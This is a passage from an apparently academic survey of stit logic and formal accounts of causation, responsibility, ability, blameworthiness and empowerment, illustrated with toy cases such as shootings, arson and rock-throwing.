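A less demanding reply is to read the tree as a game form. The rules of chess allow a player several moves, and we can work out what each would guarantee without asking whether his brain is deterministic. Xu's axioms still hold, because they depend only on how the histories are grouped. On this reading, though, what an agent sees to depends on which histories the modeller includes. We need some reason to include the history on which a terrified Beth hits Alice's arm, and the logic does not provide one.

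### What a computer can decide

How easily reasoning in stit logic can be automated depends on how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true somewhere in some model. A program that can decide this can also check whether a set of requirements on several agents is consistent, or whether a conclusion follows from premises.

Balbiani and colleagues determined how hard it is to decide whether a stit formula is satisfiable, for individual agents in a language without tenses. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. With two or more agents, it is NEXPTIME-complete, and the best general methods take time that grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. For a formula of n symbols, the procedure Balbiani and colleagues give may have to consider models with up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a billion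 when n is 30. The results are the same for Chellas and deliberative stit.

Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that satisfiability is undecidable when the language has an operator for every group of agents and there are enough agents, so no program can give the right answer for every formula. Canavotto reports that the result holds for more than two agents, while Grossi and colleagues give "more than 3".

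The lower figure, three agents, looks right. According to Grossi and colleagues, the 2008 paper translates the logic S5ⁿ into group stit. S5ⁿ has n dimensions, and each operator varies one while keeping the others fixed. In stit terms, this means varying one agent's choice while everyone else's stays the same. Balbiani and colleagues note that S5³ is already undecidable, so group stit should be undecidable with three agents. Individual stit remains decidable with three agents because its operators can hold only one agent's choice fixed at a time, whereas copying S5³ requires holding two fixed.

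Restricting the logic can restore decidability. Schwarzentruber later showed that the logic is decidable if the only group in the language is the group of all agents. Grossi and colleagues instead limit how many choices each agent has, so that a few true-or-false variables can encode those choices. The shooting example needs only two variables, one for whether Alice fires and one for whether Beth hits her arm. "Alice sees to it that φ" then means that φ is true in every state that agrees with the actual one on the first variable. A group operator keeps several variables fixed at once. Grossi and colleagues translate this bounded version of group stit into a decidable logic.

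These limits don't affect someone who already has a small model and wants to know what its agents see to. To find out whether Alice sees to Dan's death, a program only has to check the histories in her choice. The problems that take a lot of computation arise when no model is given and the program has to determine whether one exists.

### Discrete time and legal duties

Recent work has restored time to stit logic while keeping it decidable. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) treats each history as an infinite sequence of stages numbered from 0. Two histories are undivided at a stage if the state of the world is the same on both at every earlier stage. The model also specifies what each agent does at each stage and which of her available actions are permitted.

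The language has an operator X for "at the next stage", another for "until", and an operator Oᵢ for what agent i ought to see to. With "until" we can state, for example, that a borrower must pay interest every year until she repays the loan. The language can describe what individuals see to and what all the agents together see to, but it has no operators for smaller groups. Writing [Agt] for the group of all agents, one of the axioms is:

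[Agt]Xφ → X□φ

Whatever everyone's present actions jointly guarantee for the next stage will be settled when that stage arrives. This expresses the condition that nobody can choose between undivided histories, meaning that two histories can share the next stage only if everyone acts the same way on both now.

A model of this kind need not contain every path through its tree. The modeller could let Billy put off his throw at any given stage but leave out the history on which he puts it off for ever. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete for these models and that the logic is decidable, though a decidable logic can still be impractical to use. They cite a proof that satisfiability in a related temporal stit logic, without the operator for all agents, is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

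Part of their aim is to formalise the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished having a duty from having the power to change somebody's duties. In their system, what an agent ought to do now is settled, whatever anyone does now, so a change of duties takes at least one stage. Suppose that b has offered to sell a phone to a. Let p₁ be that a pays b, and p₂ that b gives a the phone. Rong and Ding express a's power to accept the offer as:

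◇[a]X(Oₐ[a]p₁ ∧ O_b[b]p₂)

One of buyer a's choices would guarantee that, at the next stage, she ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. They concede that this only approximates a legal power, because ◇ expresses physical possibility, and Hohfeld distinguished the legal power to change duties from the physical power to do the acts that change them. The formula still shows how much influence over others stit logic allows. The buyer can see to it that the seller has a duty to hand over the phone, but she cannot see to it that at the next stage he deliberatively sees to handing it over.

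## Causes and counterfactuals within stit logic

The causal tests and the stit operators give different results for almost every agent in the three running cases. The table's Halpern-Pearl column follows the 2015 definition. "Trivially" means that the agent sees to the outcome only because it is already settled, as when Suzy has already thrown and the breaking is settled.

| Agent's actual act | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl cause | Chellas stit | Deliberative stit |
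|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice fires | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beth stands still | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ann drops a match | No | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Bob drops a match | No | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy throws | No | Yes | Yes | Only if Billy might not have thrown in her place |
| Billy holds back | No | No | Trivially | No |

The verdicts on the shooting differ because stit requires a guarantee, whereas a person can cause an outcome that others could have prevented. The fire is the opposite case, since Ann's match guaranteed the fire but the fire did not depend on it. In Suzy's case, the verdict depends on what Billy does when we imagine that Suzy did not throw. Under the but-for test, he throws. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we hold fixed that he does not, while deliberative stit requires only that he could have refrained.

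A defender of stit could model the shooting differently, giving Alice a way of firing that Beth cannot interrupt. Canavotto instead accepts that standard stit covers only agents who act independently, and extends it to agents who interfere with one another.

### Expected results and opposition

Canavotto, working with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, adds action types and a relation of opposing between these types to stit models. Standard stit cannot express that two choices are both shootings. An action type, such as Alice's shooting Dan, can occur many times and always specifies who acts. An agent counts as doing an action when carrying it out, whether or not it succeeds. Each action takes one time step.

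One action opposes another if doing it generally interferes with doing the other. For example, Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting. The modeller decides which actions oppose which, provided that no action opposes itself and that whatever opposes one person's action also opposes any group action that includes it. Opposition need not be mutual. Alice's shooting Dan opposes his skipping rope, but not vice versa.

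An expected result of an action is whatever would follow if nothing opposed the action. Let u(a) mean that someone is doing a and that nothing anyone is doing opposes it. Then φ is an expected result of a when:

□(u(a) → Xφ)

Canavotto then checks whether the action actually contributed to φ. Her but-for test, under which every alternative open to the agent would have prevented φ, holds everyone else's actions fixed. Her NESS test requires that the action belong to a set of actual actions that guarantees φ and has no smaller part that does. These tests give three kinds of responsibility:

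- An agent is *potentially responsible* for φ if φ happens, was not already settled and is an expected result of what she does.
- She is *strongly responsible* if her action also passes the but-for test and she could have acted differently.
- She is *plainly responsible* if her action passes the NESS test instead, and again she could have acted differently.

Alice fires unopposed only on the history where Beth stands still, and Dan dies on that history, so his death is an expected result of Alice's firing. Nothing opposes Beth's standing still, but Dan lives on one of the histories where she does it, because Alice might not fire. His death is therefore not an expected result of Beth's standing still. Both women pass the but-for and NESS tests, so only the expected-result condition separates Alice, who is responsible in all three senses, from Beth, who is responsible in none.

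Canavotto compares this condition to the distinction in criminal law between a factual cause, which passes the but-for or NESS test, and a legal cause, which also played a substantial part. She adds that Anglo-American criminal law holds people liable for failing to act only if they had a duty of care or had created the danger themselves. The definitions agree with the law only partially, because they do not include duties and so would also clear an on-duty police officer who stood by.

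The repair removes one difficulty with standard stit, where the verdict on Alice depended on whether Beth was able to move. Alice now meets every condition even if Beth can only stand still. But the verdict on Beth now depends on Alice. Suppose it is settled that Alice will fire. Dan's death is then an expected result of Beth's standing still, and Beth is responsible in all three senses. Alice is neither strongly nor plainly responsible, because she had no alternative. Canavotto replies that the story is incomplete until we know how Alice came to have only one option, since Beth might, for example, have planted a device in Alice's brain.

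### What the repair changes

Suppose that Carl also fires at Dan, but Diana runs between them and Carl's bullet hits her instead. Dan's death is an expected result of Carl's shot, but the shot did not contribute to it, so Carl is only potentially responsible. Canavotto observes that a court could convict him of attempted murder at most. Standard stit has no operator for this kind of responsibility because it does not distinguish trying and failing from not trying.

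Another of her examples involves double prevention. Alice is closing her shop when Beth grabs her, and Carl gets in through the open door. Beth's grabbing Alice passes the but-for test for Carl's being in the shop, because the door would otherwise have closed. But Carl's being there is not an expected result of Beth's action, since he might have gone home. Carl alone is responsible for being in the shop. Double prevention inside a machine does not affect responsibility in this way, because only agents' actions can oppose one another. Alice is therefore responsible for shooting Dan however her gun's trigger works, which avoids Schaffer's objection to Hall.

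Under Canavotto's definitions, two people whose shots are each enough to kill are each plainly but not strongly responsible. By the same reasoning, so is each of the arsonists, Ann and Bob. As a group, Ann and Bob are neither strongly nor plainly responsible, because the pair of matches is not a minimal guarantee and the house could have burned with only one of them. Halpern's 2015 definition gives nearly the opposite result, with the pair as the cause and each match only part of it. Halpern requires that the house survive in one alternative, whereas Canavotto's but-for test requires that it survive in all of them.

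If two people push Dan off a cliff and neither push would have been enough, the verdicts are reversed, so that neither person is individually responsible and the group is responsible in all three senses. So a group is strongly or plainly responsible only when the result cannot be traced to a smaller part of it. Canavotto connects these cases to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of dividing responsibility among members of a group.

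When no action opposes any other, an individual is plainly responsible for an outcome exactly when she deliberatively sees to it. The new definitions therefore extend deliberative stit. Their main drawback is that the modeller has to specify which actions oppose which, just as a causal modeller has to write the equations. Canavotto suggests that we might explain opposition through conflicting goals, but leaves this for later work.

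She also worries that if the sound of Alice's shot makes Beth faint, Alice counts as responsible for the fainting. This is not obviously a mistake, because the shot did cause Beth to faint, and we can accept that without blaming Alice.

### What the others would have done

These definitions cover only agents who act at the same moment. To decide what follows from the device in Alice's brain, we have to ask whether she would have fired without it, but stit models have no rule for answering such questions. Canavotto and Eric Pacuit supply a rule for *choice-driven counterfactuals*, whose truth depends on how agents can be expected to act.

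In their main example, David bets on a coin that Max will flip. Max has a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and after hearing the bet he always picks the one that makes David lose. David bets heads and loses. If he had bet tails, he would still have lost, because Max would have picked the other coin. To count this counterfactual as true, we need a reason to set aside the history in the tree on which David bets tails and wins.

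Canavotto and Pacuit therefore mark available actions as *deviant* if they depart from the agent's default behaviour. A default may come from a habit, a preference, a duty or, for a machine, a program. It need not be rational, and the agent can break it, unlike a law of nature. For simplicity, Canavotto and Pacuit assume that at any moment a default either picks out exactly one action or leaves the agent unconstrained.

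They then apply Lewis's semantics with histories in place of worlds, and evaluate both parts of the counterfactual at the same clock time. To compare two histories for similarity, we apply these criteria in order, moving to the next only if there is a tie:

1. The more similar history shares a longer past with the actual one.
2. Fewer agents act differently at the moment when it separates from the actual one.
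3. More unconstrained agents act as they actually do.
4. It contains fewer deviant actions.

Canavotto calls models without the third criterion *rewind models* and models with it *independence models*. Suppose we replace Max with Maxine, who picks a coin without looking. David bets heads, and she happens to flip the two-tailed coin. Now suppose he had bet tails instead. In a rewind model, we go back to the bet, change it and let events unfold again, so David might have won. In an independence model, we keep Maxine's pick because nothing connects it to the bet, so he would have won.

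The second criterion explains why Bob still drops his match when we imagine Ann not dropping hers. They act at the same moment, and a history on which only Ann acts differently is closer than one on which both do, so the house would still have burned. Billy acts after Suzy, and his default is to throw exactly when she does not. On the closest history where she doesn't throw, he therefore does, and the bottle would still have broken. If Billy had no default and just happened not to throw, the bottle might have survived in a rewind model and would have survived in an independence model.

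So whether other people may respond to the changed choice decides whether the breaking depended on Suzy. Canavotto's earlier but-for test does not let them respond. If we model Suzy and Billy as choosing at the same moment, with a history on which neither throws, that test holds fixed that Billy doesn't throw and makes Suzy strongly responsible. The choice-driven counterfactual lets him throw, so the breaking does not depend on Suzy. The but-for test suits someone asking who broke the bottle, while someone deciding whether to stop Suzy in order to save the bottle needs to know what Billy would do.

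Independence models can hold too much fixed. Suppose Bob takes one of three slips of paper and receives the fruit named on it. The slips offer an orange and a grapefruit, an orange and an apple, or a grapefruit and a banana. He takes the orange and the grapefruit, and Ann then picks the banana from the fruit left on the other slips. In an independence model, Ann would still have picked the banana if Bob had taken a different slip. But Bob might have taken the slip with the banana on it, leaving none for Ann. Canavotto replies that choosing a banana over an apple is a different type of action from choosing a banana over a grapefruit, so the model should label them differently. This removes the problem, but the verdict then depends on how finely the modeller classifies choices.

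Neither kind of model determines what to assume about someone who has already broken a default. Suppose Max also has a fair coin, flips it by mistake and lets David win. We could assume that, if David had bet tails, Max would have returned to his usual behaviour, made the same mistake, made some other mistake or picked any coin at all. Under both definitions, we assume that he would have returned to his usual behaviour. That is reasonable if his mistake was a momentary slip, but not if somebody had swapped the labels on his coins.

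### Contributors, bystanders and collective action

Marek Sergot approaches causation in stit through groups. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) begins with a case from a 1925 article on proximate cause. One person poisons the water in a traveller's bottle, and another pricks the bottle, so the water runs out. The traveller leaves without water and dies.

Suppose the traveller was certain to leave and would have drunk any water he had. Once the water is poisoned, he will die whether or not anyone pricks the bottle. If he would have lived had both people left the bottle alone, the poisoner deliberatively sees to his death. The person who pricks the bottle does not, because the death is already settled by then. In a structural model with separate variables for dying of poison and dying of thirst, the person who pricked the bottle caused the death and the poisoner did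 not, since the traveller never drank the poison. Under deliberative stit, the person who sees to the death is thus whoever first made it unavoidable, even if something else killed the traveller.

For actions at a single moment, Sergot looks for the smallest sets of agents whose actions together guarantee the outcome. He counts everyone in at least one such set as a contributor and everyone else as a bystander. We can also look for the smallest sets whose actions were essential, meaning that the others' actions alone would not have guaranteed the outcome. Sergot proves that the contributors are the same either way.

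The smallest sets that are enough can differ from the smallest sets that are essential. In the arson case, Ann alone is enough and so is Bob, but only the two together are essential. In the shooting, only Alice and Beth together are enough, but each is essential. The first four rows of the opening table show opposite patterns because deliberative stit picks out individuals who are enough by themselves, while the but-for test, in these cases, picks out individuals who are essential.

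Sergot's bomb examples show that a list of who pressed a button is not enough to identify who caused an explosion. In one example, a bomb explodes only if an officer and one of her own technicians press their buttons together. Officer *a* has technicians *c* and *d*, and officer *b* has only *c*. If *a*, *b* and *d* press, the bomb explodes because of *a* and *d*. Officer *b* is a bystander although she pressed her button, since her only technician did not press his.

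More surprisingly, Sergot counts both the Leave voters and the abstainers in the 2016 Brexit referendum as contributors to the Leave result. The Leave voters alone did not guarantee it, because enough abstainers could have voted Remain. An abstainer is in Beth's position, and here too the definition does not distinguish those who acted from those who let the result happen.

Sergot's *Some Forms of Collectively Bringing About or ‘Seeing to it that’ (2021)* also divides bystanders into those who could have contributed and those who were impotent. In the referendum, Remain voters could have contributed to a Leave result, while people without a vote could not. None of these definitions requires a joint intention or any communication.

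An example from Sergot's 2008 report shows how a group can act unwittingly. Two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. If exactly one of them lifts, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. In this case, one lifts and the other does not. Neither agent alone guaranteed the breakage, since the other could have prevented it by acting differently, but together they guaranteed it, even if neither knew that anyone was at the other end.

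### Outcomes that depend on chance

Guarantees are no help when even everyone's actions together leave the result to chance. Someone who throws a vase out of a window does not guarantee that it breaks, because it may land safely. Sergot proposes that a group G is a cause of φ in such cases if φ happened but, with everyone else acting as they did, G could have acted so as to ensure that it did not. Write Ag for all the agents, Ag∖G for those outside G, and ⟨H⟩ψ for "ψ is true on some history on which the members of H act as they actually do". The condition is:

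φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]¬φ

Sergot also requires that no smaller group meet the condition. The person who threw the vase could have ensured that it stayed whole by leaving it where it was, so he broke it. It doesn't matter that he could also have broken it in some other way.

The condition also solves the problem of the man who carries a vase outdoors just before it rains. He could have ensured that the vase stayed dry, so he is a cause of its getting wet. He is not a cause of the rain, because it might have rained even if he had left the vase indoors.

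In the running cases, Sergot's condition picks out Alice, Beth, Ann and Bob together, and Suzy, provided that some history contains neither child's throw. These are the verdicts in the Halpern-Pearl column. Unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, Sergot's condition can hold fixed only other agents' actions. When both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, it picks out the two children together, because it cannot hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

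Sergot's alternative formulation tests whether a group saw to it that φ was possible, given what everyone did. Suppose eight soldiers fire at a prisoner, and every shot kills, though none was certain to. Under the original condition, the smallest group is all eight, because the prisoner might still have died if one soldier had held fire. Under the alternative, each soldier made the death possible whatever the others did. Sergot proves that the two formulations always give the same full list of people involved, though they may group them differently.

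Both formulations fail when one agent's action depends on another's. Suppose a man might jump from a high building, which would kill him, and an onlooker might scream, but only if he jumps. The man then dies in every history in which she screams, so by screaming she guarantees his death. The model is the same if we replace her with a sniper who can shoot the man only if he jumps, or if the onlooker's scream is what makes him jump.

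Sergot concludes that stit does not model causal dependence between agents, and that his definitions work when their actions are causally independent. We can put the jump before the scream, so that the death is already settled when the onlooker screams. But he thinks we sometimes have good reason to treat a sequence of actions as simultaneous. He also considers holding fixed only actions that do not causally depend on the group being examined. This might give the right verdicts, but the information about dependence would have to come from outside stit.

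### Translating between stit and causal models

*Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a Utrecht master's thesis, aimed to interpret stit logic in terms of causal models, on the grounds that each can represent parts of responsibility that the other cannot. The thesis describes causal models that use directed graphs and conditional probabilities, and notes that few people had studied how the two approaches relate.

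Simple structural models are easy to translate into stit models. When a model has one variable for each agent's action, and none of these variables depends on another, we solve the equations for every combination of actions. Each solution becomes a history, and each agent's choice is the set of histories on which her variable has a given value. The equation D = F × (1 − K) for the shooting produces exactly the four histories in its stit model. We can also translate back by reading off whether Dan dies for each combination of choices.

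Translating a stit model back into a causal model fails when the equations contain more than the pattern of outcomes. A causal model with an arrow from the jump to the scream can give the same histories and choices as one with an arrow from the scream to the jump, so we cannot recover the original causal model from the stit model. Chance is a separate problem, because one combination of choices in a stit model may leave several histories open, whereas an ordinary structural equation allows only one value. Beckers's nondeterministic equations can represent the open values, but a model with conditional probabilities also requires the likelihood of each history, which a standard stit tree does not specify.

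Adding defaults to the tree recovers some of the missing causal information. We can mark it as deviant for Billy to hold back when Suzy does not throw, which serves the same purpose as the equation BT = 1 − ST. The tree still contains the history on which he breaks this default, so one model can represent both what Billy would have done and what he could have done.

Late preemption is harder to translate. Halpern and Pearl's verdict relies on a situation in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses the bottle. If Billy never misses, no history in the tree contains that situation. A stit version of their definition would therefore have to include courses of events that are impossible according to the tree.

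## Ability and degrees of control

Beth did not save Dan, but she could have. The stit operators describe what an agent does, so to express what she could have done we have to combine them with ◇, the sign for possibility. John Horty and Nuel Belnap proposed in 1995 that an agent i is able to see to it that φ when this formula is true:

◇[i]φ

Here [i] is Chellas stit, so the formula is true at a moment if and only if i has a choice there such that φ holds on every history in it. Canavotto observes that ability in this sense involves both potentiality, since such a choice must exist, and control over the result, since φ must hold on all of its histories. Those histories cover everything the other agents might do at the same time, so being able to see to it that φ means having a choice that guarantees φ whatever the others do.

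Alice and Beth are each able to see to it that Dan lives, but neither is able to see to it that he dies, because the other could prevent it. In the fire example, Ann and Bob are each able to see to it that the house burns, but neither is able to keep it standing. Using deliberative stit in the formula instead would exclude outcomes that are already settled.

*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich 2022) treats ability as a single operator and gives axioms for it. One axiom implies that an agent who has an ability at a moment has it on every history through that moment, so Beth is able to save Dan even on the history where she stands still. An agent may be able to see to each of two things without being able to see to both. For example, a traveller who can afford only one ticket is able to see to it that she is in Paris tomorrow and able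 to see to it that she is in Rome tomorrow, but not able to see to it that she is in both.

### What a group can force

Game theorists describe the same kind of power with an effectivity function, which lists, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A group can force a set if it has a joint action that leads to an outcome in the set whatever the other players do. In the arson case, the possible outcomes are that the house burns and that it stands. Ann and Bob can each force {burns} and, trivially, {burns, stands}. Together they can also force {stands}.

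Marc Pauly's coalition logic turns effectivity into an operator on sentences. Under two of its principles, a group that can force an outcome can also force whatever follows from it, and two groups with no members in common can together force both outcomes if each can force one of them. So two such groups can never force incompatible outcomes. If Ann can force the fire, Bob cannot force the house to stand, because together they could then force both, which is impossible.

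In coalition logic, ability always concerns the next state of the world, so "group J can force φ" becomes ◇[J]Xφ in stit logic, where X means "at the next step". Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard proved in 2006 that this translation works if time proceeds in steps without end and everyone's choices together determine the next moment. Herzig and Lorini (2009) explain in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality* why the X is needed. It may be certain that a lamp will be on at the next step and that somebody will then be able to turn it off for the step after. Without the X, these claims would contradict each other. Unlike coalition logic, stit logic can also express what a group actually does.

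Herzig and Lorini also show how much it matters whether an agent has one choice that works against everything others might do, or only an effective response to each thing they might do. Game theorists call the first α-ability and the second, weaker kind β-ability. In one example, two people look after a plant, and each can water it or do nothing. It survives if exactly one of them waters it and dies otherwise. Neither person can see to it that the plant lives, because the other could spoil either choice. But each has β-ability both to keep the plant alive and to kill it, because whatever the other does, one response would keep it alive and the other would kill it. β-ability is of little use if they choose at the same moment, but if one of them can see what the other has done before choosing, her β-ability becomes α-ability.

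### Lucky hits

Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility. For example, a beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once by luck. Her hit was possible, since whatever happens is possible, but it does not follow that she was able to hit the bullseye. The formula ◇[i]φ preserves this distinction. It can be false even though she hit, because her throw left open histories on which the dart misses.

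The best throw by Kenny's expert could also miss. If ability requires a guarantee of success, she is no more able than the beginner to hit the bullseye, which is not what we mean when we call her an expert.

The verdict also depends on how finely we divide the players' choices. If each exact movement of the arm counts as a separate choice, there may well be a movement available to the beginner that would guarantee a hit. She would then have the ability in the stit sense, even though she has no way of picking out that movement from the many that miss.

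### Knowing which choice works

A burglar faces a safe that opens to exactly one of 1,000 combinations. One of her choices would guarantee that the safe opens, so in the stit sense she is able to open it. She even knows that she has such a choice, but she does not know which one it is, so she would be wrong to promise her accomplices that she can open the safe.

We can express the difference by adding an operator Kᵢ for "i knows that". Let φ be that the safe is open. These two formulas differ only in the order of the first two operators:

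Kᵢ◇[i]Xφ
◇Kᵢ[i]Xφ

The formula that begins with Kᵢ means that the burglar knows some choice of hers would open the safe, which is true. The one that begins with ◇ means that she has some choice which she would know opens the safe, which is false until somebody tells her the combination. Herzig and Lorini use a simpler case with the same form, in which someone can flip a light switch or leave it alone but cannot see whether the light is on. She knows that one of these acts would result in the light being on, but she doesn't know which. They hold that only ◇Kᵢ[i]Xφ captures a real power to ensure φ, because such power requires being aware of one's capability as well as having it.

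If the burglar dials at random and the safe opens, stit logic counts her as having seen to it that the safe is open. This differs from the beginner's hit because her choice guaranteed the result. On the account in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023), she would be causally but not informationally responsible for the open safe, because informational responsibility requires that she brought it about knowingly.

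Logicians still disagree about how to formalise knowing how. Khaitovich attributes ◇Kᵢ[i]φ to Broersen and contrasts it with a proposal by Horty and Eric Pacuit. A choice in stit logic is a particular act at a particular moment, and the burglar cannot tell which of 1,000 possible moments she is at. To say she knows what an act would lead to, we have to decide which acts at those moments count as the same. "Dialling the right combination" opens the safe at all of them, but she cannot follow it as an instruction. Horty and Pacuit therefore sort acts into types, and say an agent has an ability only if there is a single type of act that she knows guarantees the result. Ramírez Abarca adds a condition meant to ensure that an agent has the same acts available in situations she cannot tell apart. "Dial 417" meets this condition, unlike "dial the right combination".

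### Differences in probability

None of these formulas can distinguish an expert who hits the bullseye eight times in ten from a beginner who hits it twice in a hundred. For that we need probabilities. The simplest measure compares the probability of an outcome under one act with its probability under another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write it as δ:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ after do(a)) − P(φ after do(a′)))

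The probabilities are those that hold before the agent acts, and they reflect uncertainty about both the circumstances and how the world works. If a makes φ less likely than a′ does, δ is 0. Compared with not throwing, the expert's throw has a δ of 0.8 for hitting the bullseye and the beginner's has a δ of 0.02. The expert's δ would be lower if a′ were a slightly less careful throw.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use δ to define how blameworthy an act is for a particular outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. He does not pull it. For each of the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so he is not blameworthy for those. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because pulling the lever would have made that death less likely.

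They also take account of what the alternative would have cost. Suppose that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, yet we do not usually blame people for failing to sacrifice themselves. If c(a) is the expected cost of act a, the degree of blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is:

δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The overall degree is the highest value that any alternative a′ gives. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the cost counts. Suppose it was certain that Alice would fire and that a blow to her arm would save Dan, so that δ is 1 for Beth's standing still. If hitting Alice's arm would have cost Beth 6 units more than standing still, her blameworthiness is 0.4 when N is 10 and 0.9 when N is 60. Since costs can include danger and emotional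 upheaval, Beth's terror can reduce her blameworthiness whether or not it left her any choice. But the definition does not determine how large the reduction should be.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to use the probabilities that an agent ought to have had instead of his own. Somebody who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, but they would not excuse him for that.

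A high δ does not always justify praise or blame. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, δ for Tom's living is 1, because Bob could have shot him, but it would be odd to praise Bob for not shooting him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore judge praiseworthiness by comparing an act only with a default, such as doing nothing, and they require that the agent intended the outcome.

Suppose that 100 fishermen share a stock of fish that will collapse if more than two of them overfish, and all 100 do. If each is justifiably certain that the others will overfish, his own restraint would make no difference, so δ is 0 for each of them. As a group, however, they are fully blameworthy, because they could have agreed to fish less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it disconcerting that the individual degrees can be so low, and suggest dividing the group's blame among its members with an older measure.

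### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern proposed that measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They start from the fact that causation is all or nothing. Under the early Halpern-Pearl definition, each of the 11 voters in an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the winner's six voters in a 6–5 election. Yet a single vote seems to matter less in the 11–0 case.

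They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act is not a cause at all, the degree is 0. In the 6–5 vote, the result depends on each winning vote, so k is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, it would be 1/501. For the fishermen, 97 others would have to hold back before the outcome depended on one man's overfishing, so each has degree 1/98.

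Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a single vote in the 11–0 election is only part of a cause. The number is still the same, because the smallest set of votes that would have changed the result if cast differently has six members.

Ann and Bob each have degree 1/2 for the fire, since one match would have to change before the other became decisive. Alice and Beth each have degree 1 for Dan's death, so the degrees do not have to add up to 1. They measure how close an act came to being decisive and should not be read as shares. Engineers can use them to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has degree 1 for keeping the system running, its failure alone would stop the system. If three components could each do the job alone, each has degree 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two.

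Like the verdicts on causation, the degree of responsibility depends on the model. When Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree is 1/2 in the model with three variables, because the bottle's shattering depends on her throw only if we suppose that Billy did not throw. Her degree is 1 in the model with separate variables for each rock's hitting the bottle, because there we need only hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to rule out as unreasonable the situation in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and his rock still does not hit. Her degree is then 1/2.

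*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. This gives some support to the measure's ordering of cases, but less to the exact fractions it assigns.

The degree of responsibility is defined relative to all the relevant facts, which an agent may not know. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is the average of her act's degree of responsibility across the situations she considers possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree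 of blame of 1/10.

A doctor who had no idea that a drug was dangerous for a patient has a degree of blame of 0 for the patient's death, even if her degree of responsibility is 1. But Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that what the doctor should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what she did know.

Degree of blame and degree of blameworthiness can differ widely. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will drop his match. The house will burn whatever she does, so δ and her degree of blameworthiness are both 0. Her degree of blame is 1/2, because she expects that she and Bob will each drop a match that is enough to burn the house. The degree of blame is the better measure for a court that wants to hold both arsonists to account, but someone deciding whether it is worth stopping Ann needs δ.

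### Empowerment

The measures so far concern one outcome and a particular act. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, also use a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent can affect its surroundings in general. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) defines empowerment in a given situation as the channel capacity between the agent's action and a future state.

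Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication. We treat the act as a message and the later state as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between them is the amount by which learning the act reduces our uncertainty about the state, in bits:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S before we know the act A, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference between the two depends on how often the agent chooses each act, and the capacity is the largest difference that any way of choosing can give. A light switch that always works has a capacity of 1 bit because it lets the agent select between two states, while a disconnected switch has a capacity of 0. An agent who can reliably select any one of eight states has a capacity of 3 bits.

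Seitzer and colleagues studied when a robot arm can influence a particular object. An arm can move an object on a table only when it can touch the object, and for much of its early training it cannot. Their measure is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state, with actions chosen uniformly at random. It is easier to compute than empowerment, never exceeds single-step empowerment, and can be calculated separately for each object. They trained a neural network to predict how the object would move after each action, then compared its predictions across a sample of actions. If the predictions are all the same, the arm has no influence.

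In two simulated tasks, sliding an object by hitting it and picking up an object with an arm, the measure identified the moments of influence with an average precision of 0.98 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A simpler measure, based only on how uncertain the object's next state was, scored 0.47 and 0.73. The learning program also needed less data to learn the tasks when it received a bonus for reaching situations where it had influence.

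Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not identify which individual actions are causes. If the arm is next to the object and moves away, the object stays put, but it would have moved if the arm had pushed it. So by the but-for test, moving away is as much a cause of where the object ends up as pushing it would have been. Empowerment likewise describes an agent's situation and what the agent could do in it, which makes it closer to ability than to causing.

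### One unreliable switch

Suppose a woman can set a switch to up or down. With a probability of 0.75, up turns the lamp on and down turns it off. Otherwise, up turns it off and down turns it on.

She is unable to see to it that the lamp is on, because each setting allows a history in which it is off. She is also unable to see to it that the lamp is off.

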